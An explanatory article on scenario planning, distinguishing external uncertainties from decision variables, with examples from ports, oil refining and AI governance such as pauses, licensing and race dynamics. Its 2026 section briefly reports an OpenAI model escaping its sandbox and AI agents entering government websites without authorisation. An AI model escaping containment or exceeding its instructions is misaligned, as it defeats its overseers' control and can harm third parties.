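# External uncertainties and decision variables in AI scenario axes

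## Scenario sets and their axes

Scenario planning is a way to make decisions whose results depend on a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write several contrasting descriptions of the future, called scenarios, and ask how each course of action would fare in each one. The scenarios in a set differ along a few variables, usually two, called axes. An axis may represent something the people using the scenarios can't control, such as a drought, or something they could decide themselves, such as whether to build a reservoir. Scenario sets about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often include both kinds of axis.

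### What a scenario is

The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a federal report on the use of scenarios in climate research, defines a scenario as "a description of potential future conditions, developed to inform decision-making under uncertainty". The definition is deliberately loose, so the decision can concern anything and can belong to a person, a firm or a government. The practice grew out of war games, which Prussia formalised in the nineteenth century to train officers. In the 1940s and 1950s, analysts, mainly at the RAND Corporation, adapted them to international crises and borrowed the word "scenario" from film and theatre, where it means a brief plot outline. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell later brought the method into business strategy.

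Forecasts and scenarios differ in how much confidence their authors claim. In the usage described by the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, predictions and forecasts claim the most, projections claim less and often depend on stated assumptions, and scenarios claim the least. A scenario must still be likely enough to deserve the attention of busy people. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a UK Government Office for Science manual for civil servants, describes a second difference. Scenario writers let the system itself change, whereas most forecasting models extend past trends. Users of these models can change inputs such as economic growth, but the model's assumptions about how the whole system works stay fixed and become outdated over decades.

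A scenario also differs from a plan, which records what its owner intends to do. The scenario describes conditions the plan may run into, and a plan that suits one set of conditions can fail badly in another. The Government Office for Science warns teams to present their scenarios as possible futures, since readers easily mistake them for plans.

This is also why scenarios come in sets. Several scenarios can show the range of possible futures, while readers tend to take a single one as a prediction. Most exercises use between two and seven, and specialists most often recommend three or four. A set this small can vary only a few things, so the writers usually settle on a single best guess for everything else. The choice of what to vary therefore shapes most of what follows. If experts still disagree after examining a question carefully, the team can also write a separate scenario for each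 view instead of compromising between them.

### The two-by-two procedure

The most common method crosses two uncertainties to produce four scenarios. Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, popularised an eight-step version in his book *The Art of the Long View*. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a guide from an arts and futures group, fits those steps into a workshop of a day or less. RANE's *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015), from a risk-intelligence firm, allows three or four months for a full project, with interviews, two workshops and at least a month of research and writing in between. The guides divide the work differently, but it can be summarised in six steps. To illustrate them, this section uses an invented case in which the board of a port authority has to decide whether to build a second container terminal.

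The board starts by stating the decision and who will take it. The Government Office for Science calls this the scoping question and expects it to set the boundaries of the subject, the time horizon and the decisions that the work will inform. The boundaries matter because a team studying the future of the car can miss changes that a team studying mobility would notice. The scenario user is the person or body whose decision the scenarios are meant to inform, in this case the board. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program found that real exercises often "muddle through with vagueness, confusion, or disagreement" about their purpose and intended user. An exercise that starts from a broad worry, such as terrorism or climate change, may not be meant for any particular user or decision.

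Next the team lists driving forces, or drivers, which are present or emerging trends likely to shape the issue. Many teams work through a checklist such as PESTLE, which covers political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental forces. The Government Office for Science advises wording each driver to show its direction, such as "sustained economic growth in China" rather than "the economy". The port's list might include the growth of sea trade, the size of ships, emission rules, and whether the national government builds a freight railway to the docks.

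The team then ranks the drivers by importance and by uncertainty, usually by placing them on a grid. It should act now on drivers that are important and fairly certain, whatever else happens. Unimportant drivers can wait, though the team should occasionally review the uncertain ones. It chooses the axes from the drivers that are both important and uncertain, which are called the critical uncertainties. Suppose that trade growth and the railway rank highest on both measures for the port.

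The team turns each critical uncertainty into an axis by describing it as a line between two opposite outcomes. The Government Office for Science suggests starting with at least ten candidates. It adds that the ends of an axis should be extremes of the uncertainty, though not necessarily good and bad, and that the two axes should be independent of each other. If fast trade growth made the railway certain, for example, fast growth without the railway could never occur, and one corner of the matrix would be empty.

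Each combination of ends then becomes a story. The writers fill in how people in that world work, travel, trade and govern themselves, and how the world got there from the present. They also give each story a name, preferably one that does not reveal which future they like. For the port the four stories might begin like this:

| | Sea trade grows fast | Sea trade stagnates |
|---|---|---|
| **The government builds the railway** | Cargo outruns the quays, and inland customers compete for space | The port takes business from its rivals in a flat market |
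| **The government does not build it** | Ships arrive full, and containers pile up behind the gates | The existing terminal stands half empty |

Finally, the board tests its options against all four scenarios, which planners call stress-testing or wind-tunnelling. They list the options down the side of a table and the scenarios across the top, then judge whether each option is robust, needs changing or is useless in each scenario. A large terminal might be very profitable in the first scenario and ruin the port in the last, while a terminal built in stages might remain viable in all four. An option that works in every scenario can go forward, one that works in none needs rethinking, and one that works in some can become a contingency plan. The Government Office for Science says testers must not alter a scenario to make a favoured policy look better.

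### Where a choice can slip in

The weak point is the ranking, because participants judge how important and how uncertain each driver is but don't have to consider who controls it.

Suppose somebody at the port adds "whether the port deepens its approach channel" to the list. The item is important because only a deep channel admits the largest ships, and it is uncertain because the board has not made up its mind. It therefore goes in the top corner of the grid and may well become an axis, although the board itself will decide it. Such items have an advantage in the ranking because drivers are scored on importance and uncertainty, and people commission scenarios about decisions that are important and still open.

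When the channel is an axis, the port has already dug it in two of the four scenarios and not in the other two. In the last step, the board can therefore no longer ask how digging would turn out across all four. It has replaced an external uncertainty, something important that its own choice does not settle, with a decision variable, which it settles by choosing.

Published guides differ in how far they allow factors within a group's control to become axes. UNDP, the United Nations development agency, has teams narrow their list of drivers by impact, uncertainty and the links between drivers. FoAM goes further and tells groups whose problem is mainly local to rank local factors together with outside forces, accepting that the axes "could be a mix of internal and external forces". *The Futures Toolkit* covers control, but only in exercises other than driver mapping, which supplies the axes.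 In backcasting, for example, a team works backwards from a future it wants and scores each necessary event as wholly, partly or not at all within its control. Yet the same manual describes stress-testing as a trial of policies against "possible external conditions", so it relies on the drivers being external, which nobody had to check when ranking them.

In *Making sense of the future* (2018), a blog post promoting an earlier edition of the toolkit, the office asked which changes lie outside the control of "government, businesses and individuals". Read literally, that test is too strict to be of much use, because it would exclude every law and every investment. It would rule out even the port's railway, which is a good axis for the port.

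A scenario axis can be a decision made by someone other than the user, as in one of the earliest matrices. *Methods for Building Scenarios* recounts how Pierre Wack, then director of economics at Shell Française, drew it in 1968. One axis was the availability of natural gas, and the other was whether France would liberalise its oil regime or keep it as it was. The French state would make that decision, and Shell had to be ready for either outcome.

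A careful facilitator would probably catch the mistake about the channel by comparing the proposed axes with the decision the board stated at the start. But this works only if the team has named its user and its decision, which many teams have not done.

### Exploratory and normative scenarios

The port's four stories are exploratory scenarios, which describe what could happen, whether or not anyone wants it. A normative scenario starts from a future that its authors want to reach or avoid. The board would be writing one if it imagined a port with no diesel lorries in 2045 and then worked out what would have to happen first. The usual method is backcasting, which gives an idea of whether a goal is feasible, what it would cost and what it depends on. Planners can also start from a disaster and reason back to the conditions for avoiding it.

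In practice every scenario contains some elements included because they are plausible and others included because somebody wants or fears them. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program asks only that writers keep clear which are which. Some analysts favour backcasting because it puts the writers' wishes openly in the end state, which may keep those wishes out of the reasoning about how to get there. But writers who badly want a goal tend to make it look easy to reach, and the program cites the Japanese war games before the Battle of Midway as a striking example.

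The distinction matters for axes because the user's choices play a different role in each kind of scenario. A backcast includes the user's own actions in the story because the exercise is meant to find them, while the stories in an exploratory matrix are meant to test those actions.

### Scenarios about AI

Three choices recur in writing about the future of AI. Pausing means halting the development of more capable systems for a time. One company can pause alone, several companies or states can agree to pause, or a government can order a pause. Racing means companies or states hurry development to avoid falling behind a rival, and usually do less safety work as a result. Regulating means legislatures and public agencies set binding rules for developers, such as tests a system must pass before release.

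*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), explains why planners might want scenarios as well as forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasters of AGI have no past cases to check their accuracy against, and the benchmarks they rely on often stop being informative within two years. Experts also disagree, even when they have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. The 2023 survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the RAND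 team checked it. The review synthesises published work, so the reliability of these numbers depends on the original surveys.

Sarma and colleagues point out that, even with better forecasts, a decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening would know little about whether a given action would change that chance. They therefore recommend using forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools", much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to work out how timelines would shift under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

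The review addresses its advice on using forecasts mainly to the US government, whose own actions include investment and diplomacy. By contrast, the Shell planner Kees van der Heijden defined scenarios in 1996 as descriptions of the external world, and wrote that "what happens in them is essentially outside our own control". The U.S. Climate Change Science Program reprints his definition. Whether an axis fits it depends on who is reading the scenarios. Suppose a matrix has the speed of technical progress on one axis and "pause" or "race" on the other. A small country with no AI industry could treat both axes as external. The government of a country where the leading developers work could not, because its own decisions affect the second axis.

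## External uncertainties and decision variables

An external uncertainty is a factor that affects the outcome but whose value the scenario user does not know and cannot set. A decision variable is a factor whose value the user chooses, and each possible value is an option. In the port example, the growth of sea trade is an external uncertainty and the depth of the approach channel is a decision variable.

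Each part of the first definition rules something out. The price of a cargo the port never handles may be unknown and beyond the board's control, but it doesn't affect the terminal. The number of twenty-year-olds in 2040 matters to a port that will need workers, and the board can't change it, but those people have already been born, so planners can use nearly the same figure in every scenario. The last part rules out the depth of the channel, which the board will decide.

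The number of shipping lines that call at the port is harder to classify. The board does not decide it, but a deeper channel would probably attract more lines. Much of the difficulty in applying the distinction comes from variables like this, which a user can influence but not control.

### The organisation and its environment

In *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, van der Heijden compares scenario planning to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. The strategy is the model, and the scenarios are the wind conditions. The comparison helps explain why his 1996 definition limits scenarios to what the user cannot control. If the wind changed every time the engineers changed the wing, they could not tell which change had made the aircraft fly better.

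Van der Heijden calls the organisation the "self" and everything it faces the "environment". He uses scenarios to describe the environment and a "business idea" to describe the self. A business idea is an account of what the organisation does better than its rivals and how that pays for its growth. One of his examples is a small oil refining company whose plants are closer to its customers than those of its international competitors, and which has close ties to a local crude oil producer. Those advantages belong to the self, but the company can't choose them afresh each year, so the self includes the results of earlier decisions as well as decision variables.

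In his 1996 book, van der Heijden also divided an organisation's environment in two. The contextual environment consists of forces that affect the organisation but that it can hardly influence, such as economic growth or a war. The transactional environment consists of the customers, suppliers and competitors it deals with, which it both influences and is influenced by. Scenarios mainly describe the contextual environment, and strategy concerns how to act in the transactional one. Shell seems to have worked roughly like this. In Ethik und Militär's *transformative scenario planning working together to change the future* (2018), a former head of Shell's scenario team recalls that the team described the company's political, economic, social and environmental context. Executives used those scenarios, together with others about energy markets, to develop their plans.

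Some teaching materials make separating external uncertainties from decision variables part of the procedure. In TU Delft's *Application of the technique step 5*, a university course exercise, students identify the external factors in a causal diagram before sorting them by certainty and impact. That order should keep the user's own choices out of the ranking, where the port's channel was mistakenly included. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) likewise defines scenarios for its policy staff as stories about how the external environment might develop.

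### Scenarios that contain the user's policy

Other writers include the user's choices in some scenarios and call these strategic scenarios. Lena Börjeson and colleagues, in *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), classify scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target, with two types under each question. FoAM's *scenario methods* lists the two types that explore what can happen as external and strategic scenarios. *Managing uncertainty*, a review of scenarios about food systems, explains that external scenarios concentrate on drivers outside the control of the people they are for, while strategic scenarios include policy.

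For the port, an external scenario would start with "sea trade stagnates", and a strategic one with "the port builds a large terminal and sea trade stagnates". This typology allows a scenario to contain the user's choice, and a board might well want one that does, to see what its favourite plan could lead to. But a reader needs to know which type a scenario is, since an external scenario describes something to prepare for, while a strategic one describes something that might follow from acting.

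Börjeson and colleagues also define users more broadly than this section does. They include people who write scenarios, people who use existing ones, and people who receive scenarios they didn't ask for. These groups may control different things, so we can't classify a factor as external or strategic without specifying which group we mean.

The words "exogenous" and "endogenous" also cause confusion. Foresight4Food's *Scenarios*, a guide for work on food systems, uses "exogenous" for developments that decision-makers cannot influence and "endogenous" for those they can. Modellers often call a quantity exogenous if the model takes it as an input and endogenous if the model calculates it. A quantity can therefore be exogenous in one sense and endogenous in the other. Most economic models take the tax rate as an input, even when the finance ministry reading the results sets it. Conversely, a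 model may calculate the birth rate, even though no ministry sets it.

### States, acts and levers

Decision theory draws this distinction more strictly. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage separated states of the world from acts. A state fully describes everything relevant that the decision-maker neither knows nor chooses. An act assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl makes a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Using the saucer protects the five eggs but leaves a saucer to wash.

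The cook's choice doesn't affect whether the egg is good or rotten, and Savage's way of comparing acts depends on this. If choosing the saucer turned eggs rotten, the cook could no longer compare the saucer with the bowl while holding the egg's condition fixed.

RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, carries the idea over to long-term policy. The three analysts wanted to know what governments could do soon to secure both economic growth and a healthy environment over the century. They sorted their information under four letters:

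| | Meaning | Examples from the study |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | External uncertainties, outside the decision-makers' control | Economic growth, the resilience of the environment, the cost and effectiveness of policies |
| **L** | Policy levers, the near-term actions under consideration | A tax on pollution, targets for the growth of emissions |
| **R** | Relationships that connect the other three | The equations of a simulation called Wonderland |
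| **M** | Measures for ranking the results | Gains in income, life expectancy and environmental quality |

They also put future decision-makers under X, the external uncertainties, because today's governments do not choose what their successors will know or value. They used four measures under M because some parties to the debate count only rich countries, others count the whole world, and some leave out the environment.

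The scheme fits into one line:

m = R(x, l)

Here x is the set of external conditions that a scenario fixes, l is one option, and m is the outcome. To test several options, the analyst works out m for each of them under the same x, then repeats this under another x.

RAND uses "scenario" to mean one strategy paired with one future state of the world. In this report's terms, that pairing is an option within a scenario. Readers who move between the two usages can easily mistake a strategy for an external uncertainty.

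### An oil company and a refinery

Suppose an oil company pumps 20 million barrels of crude oil a year, at a cost of $30 a barrel, and has to decide whether to build a refinery. The company is too small to affect the world price of oil. The refinery would process 36 million barrels a year, some of it from other producers, and would cost $200 million a year to finance and run. Its margin is the difference between the price of a barrel of crude and the price of the fuel made from it. The margin is $10 a barrel when crude is $40 and $4 when crude is $100, because drivers buy less fuel when it is expensive.

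The external uncertainty x is the oil price, p. The decision variable l is 1 if the company builds the refinery and 0 if it does not. The outcome m is the company's yearly profit in millions of dollars, and R is the following equation:

m = 20(p − 30) + l × [36(14 − 0.1p) − 200]

The first part is the profit on crude, which the company earns either way. The part in square brackets is what the refinery adds, which is 36 million barrels times the margin, less the yearly cost. Two oil prices and two options give four results.

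| Yearly profit, $ million | Oil at $40 | Oil at $100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 360 | 1,344 |
| **Do not build** | 200 | 1,400 |

Each column is a scenario, and the company compares its options by reading down the column. The refinery adds $160 million a year when oil costs $40 and loses $56 million when it costs $100. It pays for itself as long as oil stays below about $84.

Suppose the planners had written only two stories. In "Expansion" oil costs $100 and the company builds the refinery, and in "Retreat" oil costs $40 and it does not. Profits are $1,344 million in the first story and $200 million in the second. The higher price adds $1,200 million and the refinery subtracts $56 million, but a reader who saw only these stories could easily conclude that building adds more than a billion dollars a year. This is bundling, which means letting a choice and an outside condition change together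 between scenarios, so that nobody can tell their effects apart. The comparison needs the two missing combinations, building at $40 and not building at $100, and better writing would not make up for leaving them out.

A matrix can therefore sensibly have a decision on one axis. The refinery table does, and it works because it includes every cell and clearly labels the rows as options. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, call this the most important design for making decisions, because it shows whether the best option stays best when an important uncertainty changes.

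The equation is partly a guess. If the company's economists disagree about how much drivers cut back, the 0.1 in the formula is another external uncertainty and belongs in x with the price. RAND also notes that analysts may be quite unsure about the relationships as well as the inputs.

A variable such as the oil price can be external and still make a poor scenario axis on its own. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program quotes a complaint by Pierre Wack, the Shell planner who drew the French oil matrix, that most scenarios only put numbers on obvious uncertainties, such as oil at $20 or $40, and do not help decision-makers. Oil might reach $100 because a war had cut supplies or because a boom had raised demand for fuel, and the refinery's margins could be very different in the two cases.

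### Three tests

The simplest test for telling an external uncertainty from a decision variable is whether the user will learn the answer or decide it. This test is proposed here and not taken from the scenario literature. The oil company will learn the price of oil from the market, but it will decide at a board meeting whether to build. The past decisions discussed below show why the test works best with a date attached.

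Another test adapts a question from van der Heijden, who advises planners to stop trying to work out what will happen and ask "What do we do if...?", and then what the answer means for what they do now. He does not offer the question as a way to sort variables, but it can be used that way. Planners deciding whether to build the refinery can usefully ask what they should do if oil reaches $100, but asking what they should do if they build the refinery does not help them decide. That question might help with a later decision, about whom to hire, so the test has to refer to the decision that the scenarios are meant to inform.

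A slower test, also proposed here, is to try every option in every scenario and look for contradictions. For example, "do not build" contradicts a scenario where the refinery is already running. The test also catches choices that a scenario implies but does not state. A scenario in which the company "becomes the region's main supplier of fuel" does not mention a refinery, but it is hard to see how the company could do so without one.

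Runge and colleagues decide doubtful cases by the purpose of the exercise and its main audience. They define uncertainties as factors that no decision-maker controls, which is too strict if taken literally. It would exclude any recommendation from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though they say such a recommendation may be an uncertainty for a hospital. Defining uncertainties as factors that the scenario user doesn't control avoids this problem.

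### Decisions that others have to carry out

Control comes in degrees, as *The Scenario Culture* (2019) points out with examples from city planning. A city may set its own subsidies for solar panels but have no say over national policy. The number of roofs that end up with panels depends on both, and on how householders respond to them. It is better to split this outcome into parts than to argue about whether the city controls enough of it to call it a decision variable. The subsidy is a decision variable, and how householders would respond to a given subsidy is an external uncertainty.

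Pollution per unit of economic output tends to fall as technology improves. The RAND study splits the speed of this decline, one of its main variables, between X (external uncertainties) and L (policy levers). X covers how quickly pollution per unit would fall without any new policy and how well policies to speed up the decline would work. L covers the policies themselves.

A pause in AI development also involves both a decision variable and an external uncertainty. A government can order a pause, but it can't fully control how many companies obey. Suppose ten companies in its territory are training advanced systems, and it can order a pause with or without inspections. In one scenario, most of the companies are willing to pause. Eight would stop without inspections and nine with them. In the other, most are unwilling, and three would stop without inspections and seven with them. Each scenario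 fixes how the companies would respond to either order but leaves the choice of order to the government. Inspections would lead one more company to stop in the first scenario and four more in the second.

Here x describes a disposition, much like the condition of Savage's egg. The companies are willing or unwilling to pause even if no order ever comes, so each scenario makes sense under every option. An axis from "the pause holds" to "the pause fails" would be meaningless if the government ordered no pause, and it would mix the government's decision with the companies' response. The split is not perfect, because a government might make companies more willing by consulting them first. Planners would then have to treat consultation as another option and specify how the companies would respond to it.

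An axis can also change from a decision to an uncertainty for the same user. Runge and colleagues reviewed 17 rounds of scenarios from the U.S. COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, in which several teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for public health agencies. The early rounds had axes for vaccination and for measures such as masks and distancing. Runge and colleagues classed these axes as decisions for the first four rounds, because the agencies were still working out how strongly to promote the measures. By the fifth round, in May 2021, the agencies seemed largely resigned to what people would do, so Runge and colleagues classed the same axes as uncertainties. They made this judgement in hindsight, and say it would have been easier to make at the time with the agencies present. This is a good reason to record, when the axes are chosen, what the user thinks it can still decide.

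### Past decisions

Ten years ago, whether to build a refinery was a decision variable for the company. Now that the refinery exists, it is a known condition and appears in every scenario, but the company can still choose whether to keep it running or close it.

A user may not know all the effects of its past decisions. For example, the company may not know whether the tanks it installed ten years ago have leaked into the groundwater. This is something it will find out, so it is an external uncertainty, even if the company is to blame for the leak. "External" here means outside the user's present choice. Similarly, an AI developer may have published its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone to run and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies, and what other people have done with them since is external to its present decisions.

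Scenarios can differ from their first day because the past is uncertain. Runge and colleagues give the example of immunity that fades quickly or slowly. Each assumption implies a different history for the months before the projection begins, and so a different number of people immune at the start. These starting conditions belong in x.

Van der Heijden borrows the term "futurity" from the management professor Russell Ackoff to describe how far a decision affects what comes later. Choosing a child's school has more futurity than choosing today's meal. Decisions with high futurity are the most likely to become conditions in later scenarios, so a variable should have a date before anyone classifies it.

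### Outcomes used as axes

Sometimes an axis describes an outcome rather than a condition or a choice. Suppose a government is deciding how strictly to test advanced AI systems, and its scenarios run from "AI is safe" to "AI is dangerous". Safety is the goal of the testing, so it belongs in m. If a scenario assumes that AI is safe, strict testing and no testing both end safely, and the scenario can't help the government choose between them. The oil company would make the same mistake with an axis from "profitable" to "unprofitable". RAND guards against this by listing measures under a separate letter, and Runge and colleagues have designers specify measures, such as cases or deaths, separately from the axes.

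The remedy is to work back from the outcome to its causes and sort those. One cause might be whether today's training methods will keep producing controllable systems as AI becomes more capable. The government will find that out rather than decide it, so it can be an axis. How much testing the law requires is a decision variable, and how well developers would carry out the tests is another response to put in x. Often "AI is safe" is just loose wording for the first cause, and the planners only need to rename the axis "AI turns out to be easy to control", which leaves open whether a careless government could still end up with a disaster.

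Backcasting is the exception because it is meant to start from an outcome. A team that begins with "AI is safe in 2045" has fixed the outcome m and is looking for decisions l that lead to it. But the result still depends on outside conditions x, so a team that doesn't mention them has still assumed some, probably favourable ones.

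## Whose decision it is

The same variable can be an external uncertainty for one scenario user and a decision variable for another. Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI risk, makes this point in a post about scenario planning. The group uses the term "strategic parameters", from the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, for features of the world that largely determine which policies would help. These include rigid facts, such as how general intelligence relates to agency, and matters of current policy, such as whether international safety standards for AI exist. The group adds that "a rigid parameter for one actor might be a lever for another".

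It does not develop the idea, but one of its examples shows why the idea matters. Hua and Belfield examined how well European Union competition law would work as AI develops. Their parameters included how many companies or states are building comparable AI, and whether they compete or cooperate. A start-up would have to take both as given. The European Commission, which enforces competition law, can block a merger or forbid companies to coordinate, so its decisions partly determine both. If the Commission tests the law against a future with only three AI companies, the test is useful if there are three because computing is expensive, but circular if there are three because the Commission approved all the mergers.

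Another of the post's examples is Anthropic's set of optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. That difficulty is external for everyone, because people can work on the problem but can't decide how hard it is.

### What somebody decides and what nobody decides

*The structure of uncertainty in future low carbon pathways* (Hughes, Strachan and Gross, 2013) sorts the elements of future energy systems into pre-determined, actor-contingent and non-actor-contingent. A pre-determined element is already settled, even if it has not happened yet. An actor-contingent element depends on what an identifiable actor decides. A non-actor-contingent element is uncertain, but no actor in the system decides it. *A Sectoral Micro-Economic Approach to Scenario Selection and Development* (Flamos, 2016) applies the idea to the Greek power market and describes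 actor-contingent elements as things that actors can change or bring about "if they so choose".

All three classes appear in the port example. The number of twenty-year-olds in 2040 is pre-determined, and the growth of sea trade is non-actor-contingent. The railway and the approach channel are both actor-contingent, though the board decides only the channel. The classification therefore shows whether a factor is somebody's decision, but not whether it is the user's.

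Hughes and colleagues argue that each class calls for a different policy response. For the port, that might mean planning firmly around the workforce, keeping the terminal's size flexible in case trade stagnates, and lobbying the government about the railway. Lobbying would be pointless against a slump in world trade. If the planners record only that trade and the railway are both external, they may miss the chance to influence the railway.

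The line between pre-determined and actor-contingent elements depends on what planners assume about the actors. Hughes (2011), in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, gives the example of the oil scenarios that Pierre Wack's team presented to Shell's managers in 1972. The team compared each oil exporter's reserves with how much extra revenue the country could absorb, and found that none had both large reserves and a strong motive to pump them faster. It concluded that a cut in supply was virtually certain unless the importing countries acted together to use much less oil. Each exporter still had a choice, but Shell could treat the result as nearly settled because it assumed the exporters' motives were known and would not change. As Hughes points out, that assumption is easier to defend for one market over a few years than for a whole society over several decades.

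He also compares scenario users by their agency, or how far they can influence the system they study. Shell had little agency over the oil market, so its scenarios mainly helped it make what Hughes calls protective decisions. The French government had much more agency over France when it drew up its national plan for 1960 to 1965. Its planners looked for ways to push events towards a future they preferred, which Hughes calls proactive decision-making. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's scenarios of the early 1960s served both purposes. The United States could not control the Soviet Union, but it could prepare shelters for an attack and also act in ways that made escalation less likely.

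Several users may each have little agency but a good deal together. Scenarios can then help them build a consensus, as in the Mont Fleur exercise in South Africa in 1992. How much agency users have isn't always obvious beforehand. Shell, for example, tried to persuade governments to cut oil consumption and failed.

### Four AI variables and five users

The table below asks the same question about AI. A variable has to be quite specific before anyone can say who decides it:

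- A pause means that the leading American labs stop training more capable systems for six months.
- Export controls are US limits on selling advanced AI chips and models abroad.
- Licensing is a US requirement that developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- Algorithmic progress is the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result.

The lab in the table is American, the small state has no AI industry, and the campaign group wants stricter US regulation. The entries are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

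| | US government | Chinese government | Leading lab | Small state | Campaign group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause in training** | Chooses: it can order one, though it may need a new law | Influences: it can offer to pause its own labs | Chooses for itself, influences the others | Takes as given: it hosts none of the labs | Influences: it can win over voters and lab staff |
| **Export controls** | Chooses: it writes the rules | Influences: it can bargain or retaliate | Influences: it lobbies and gives technical advice | Takes as given: it has little to bargain with | Influences: it lobbies and publishes evidence |
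| **Licensing** | Chooses: Congress can pass a law | Takes as given: it has little say in US domestic law | Influences: it lobbies and helps to draft standards | Takes as given: it has no vote in Congress | Influences: it lobbies and proposes bills |
| **Algorithmic progress** | Influences: it funds research and can restrict computing | Influences: it has similar means | Influences: it sets a research budget but not what the research finds | Takes as given: it has few researchers | Takes as given: it does no technical research |

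The small state could use any of these four variables as a scenario axis. The US government could use only algorithmic progress, and even that needs splitting, like pollution in the RAND study, because the government sets the size of its research grants.

The campaign group is in a more awkward position because it exists to influence decisions it can't make. If it writes scenarios in which Congress passes or rejects licensing, it has assumed in advance whether its campaign works. A more useful axis would be how open Congress is to persuasion. The group could then compare a large campaign with a small one at each end of that axis.

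### Pauses and rules in 2026

OpenAI twice made the choice that the table assigns to a leading lab. In August 2026, it paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI, 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

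Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the September pause came after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Its managers could make that decision alone. Other labs had to wait to find out, so OpenAI's pause was an external uncertainty for them.

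A voluntary pause across the industry would require rival labs to agree. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating such a pause, and that agreement might be hard to reach. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had written in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop its own work if the risk became unacceptable. He also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Mandatory rules would take some choices away from OpenAI, but they would also bind its competitors.

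On 29 September the White House left much of the control with the companies. Six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". How strictly a company audits itself under the accord is a decision variable for the company and an external uncertainty for the White House.

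The government had taken the opposite approach in June. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Developers normally decide whether to offer a model, but for those nineteen days the government decided for Anthropic. The episode also makes two rows of the table harder to separate, because the department used export controls to do much of what a licensing law would do.

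By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A senator can vote on such a bill, but Commerce Department officials can advise on it and prepare for it, so its passage is largely an external uncertainty for them. "The US government" is therefore too broad a user for many purposes, and planners need to know which part of it they are writing for.

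### Why nobody chooses a race

A lab can decide to hurry, but a race takes at least two participants. Suppose labs A and B each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back for more safety work. The numbers are the values each lab places on each result.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

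If B holds, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding. Racing is therefore better for A by one point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each lab can choose only its own move, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon used in the title of a 2025 paper on the race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites that paper.

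Now suppose that customers avoid a system built in a hurry whenever they can buy a more carefully tested one. A lab that races alone gets 2.5 instead of 4. Two racing labs still get 2 each, because customers have no safer product to turn to. If B holds, A now does better by holding too, getting 3 instead of 2.5. If B races, A still does better by racing. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither lab would gain by changing its move alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

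In the stag hunt, A's best move depends on what it believes about B. Let q be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold. The average results A can expect are:

Hold: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Race: 2.5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 0.5q

Holding is better when q is more than two-thirds, so A should hold if it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B will hold, but race if it thinks the chance is 60 percent. Two pairs of labs with identical payoffs could therefore end up in opposite situations because of what they believed about each other.

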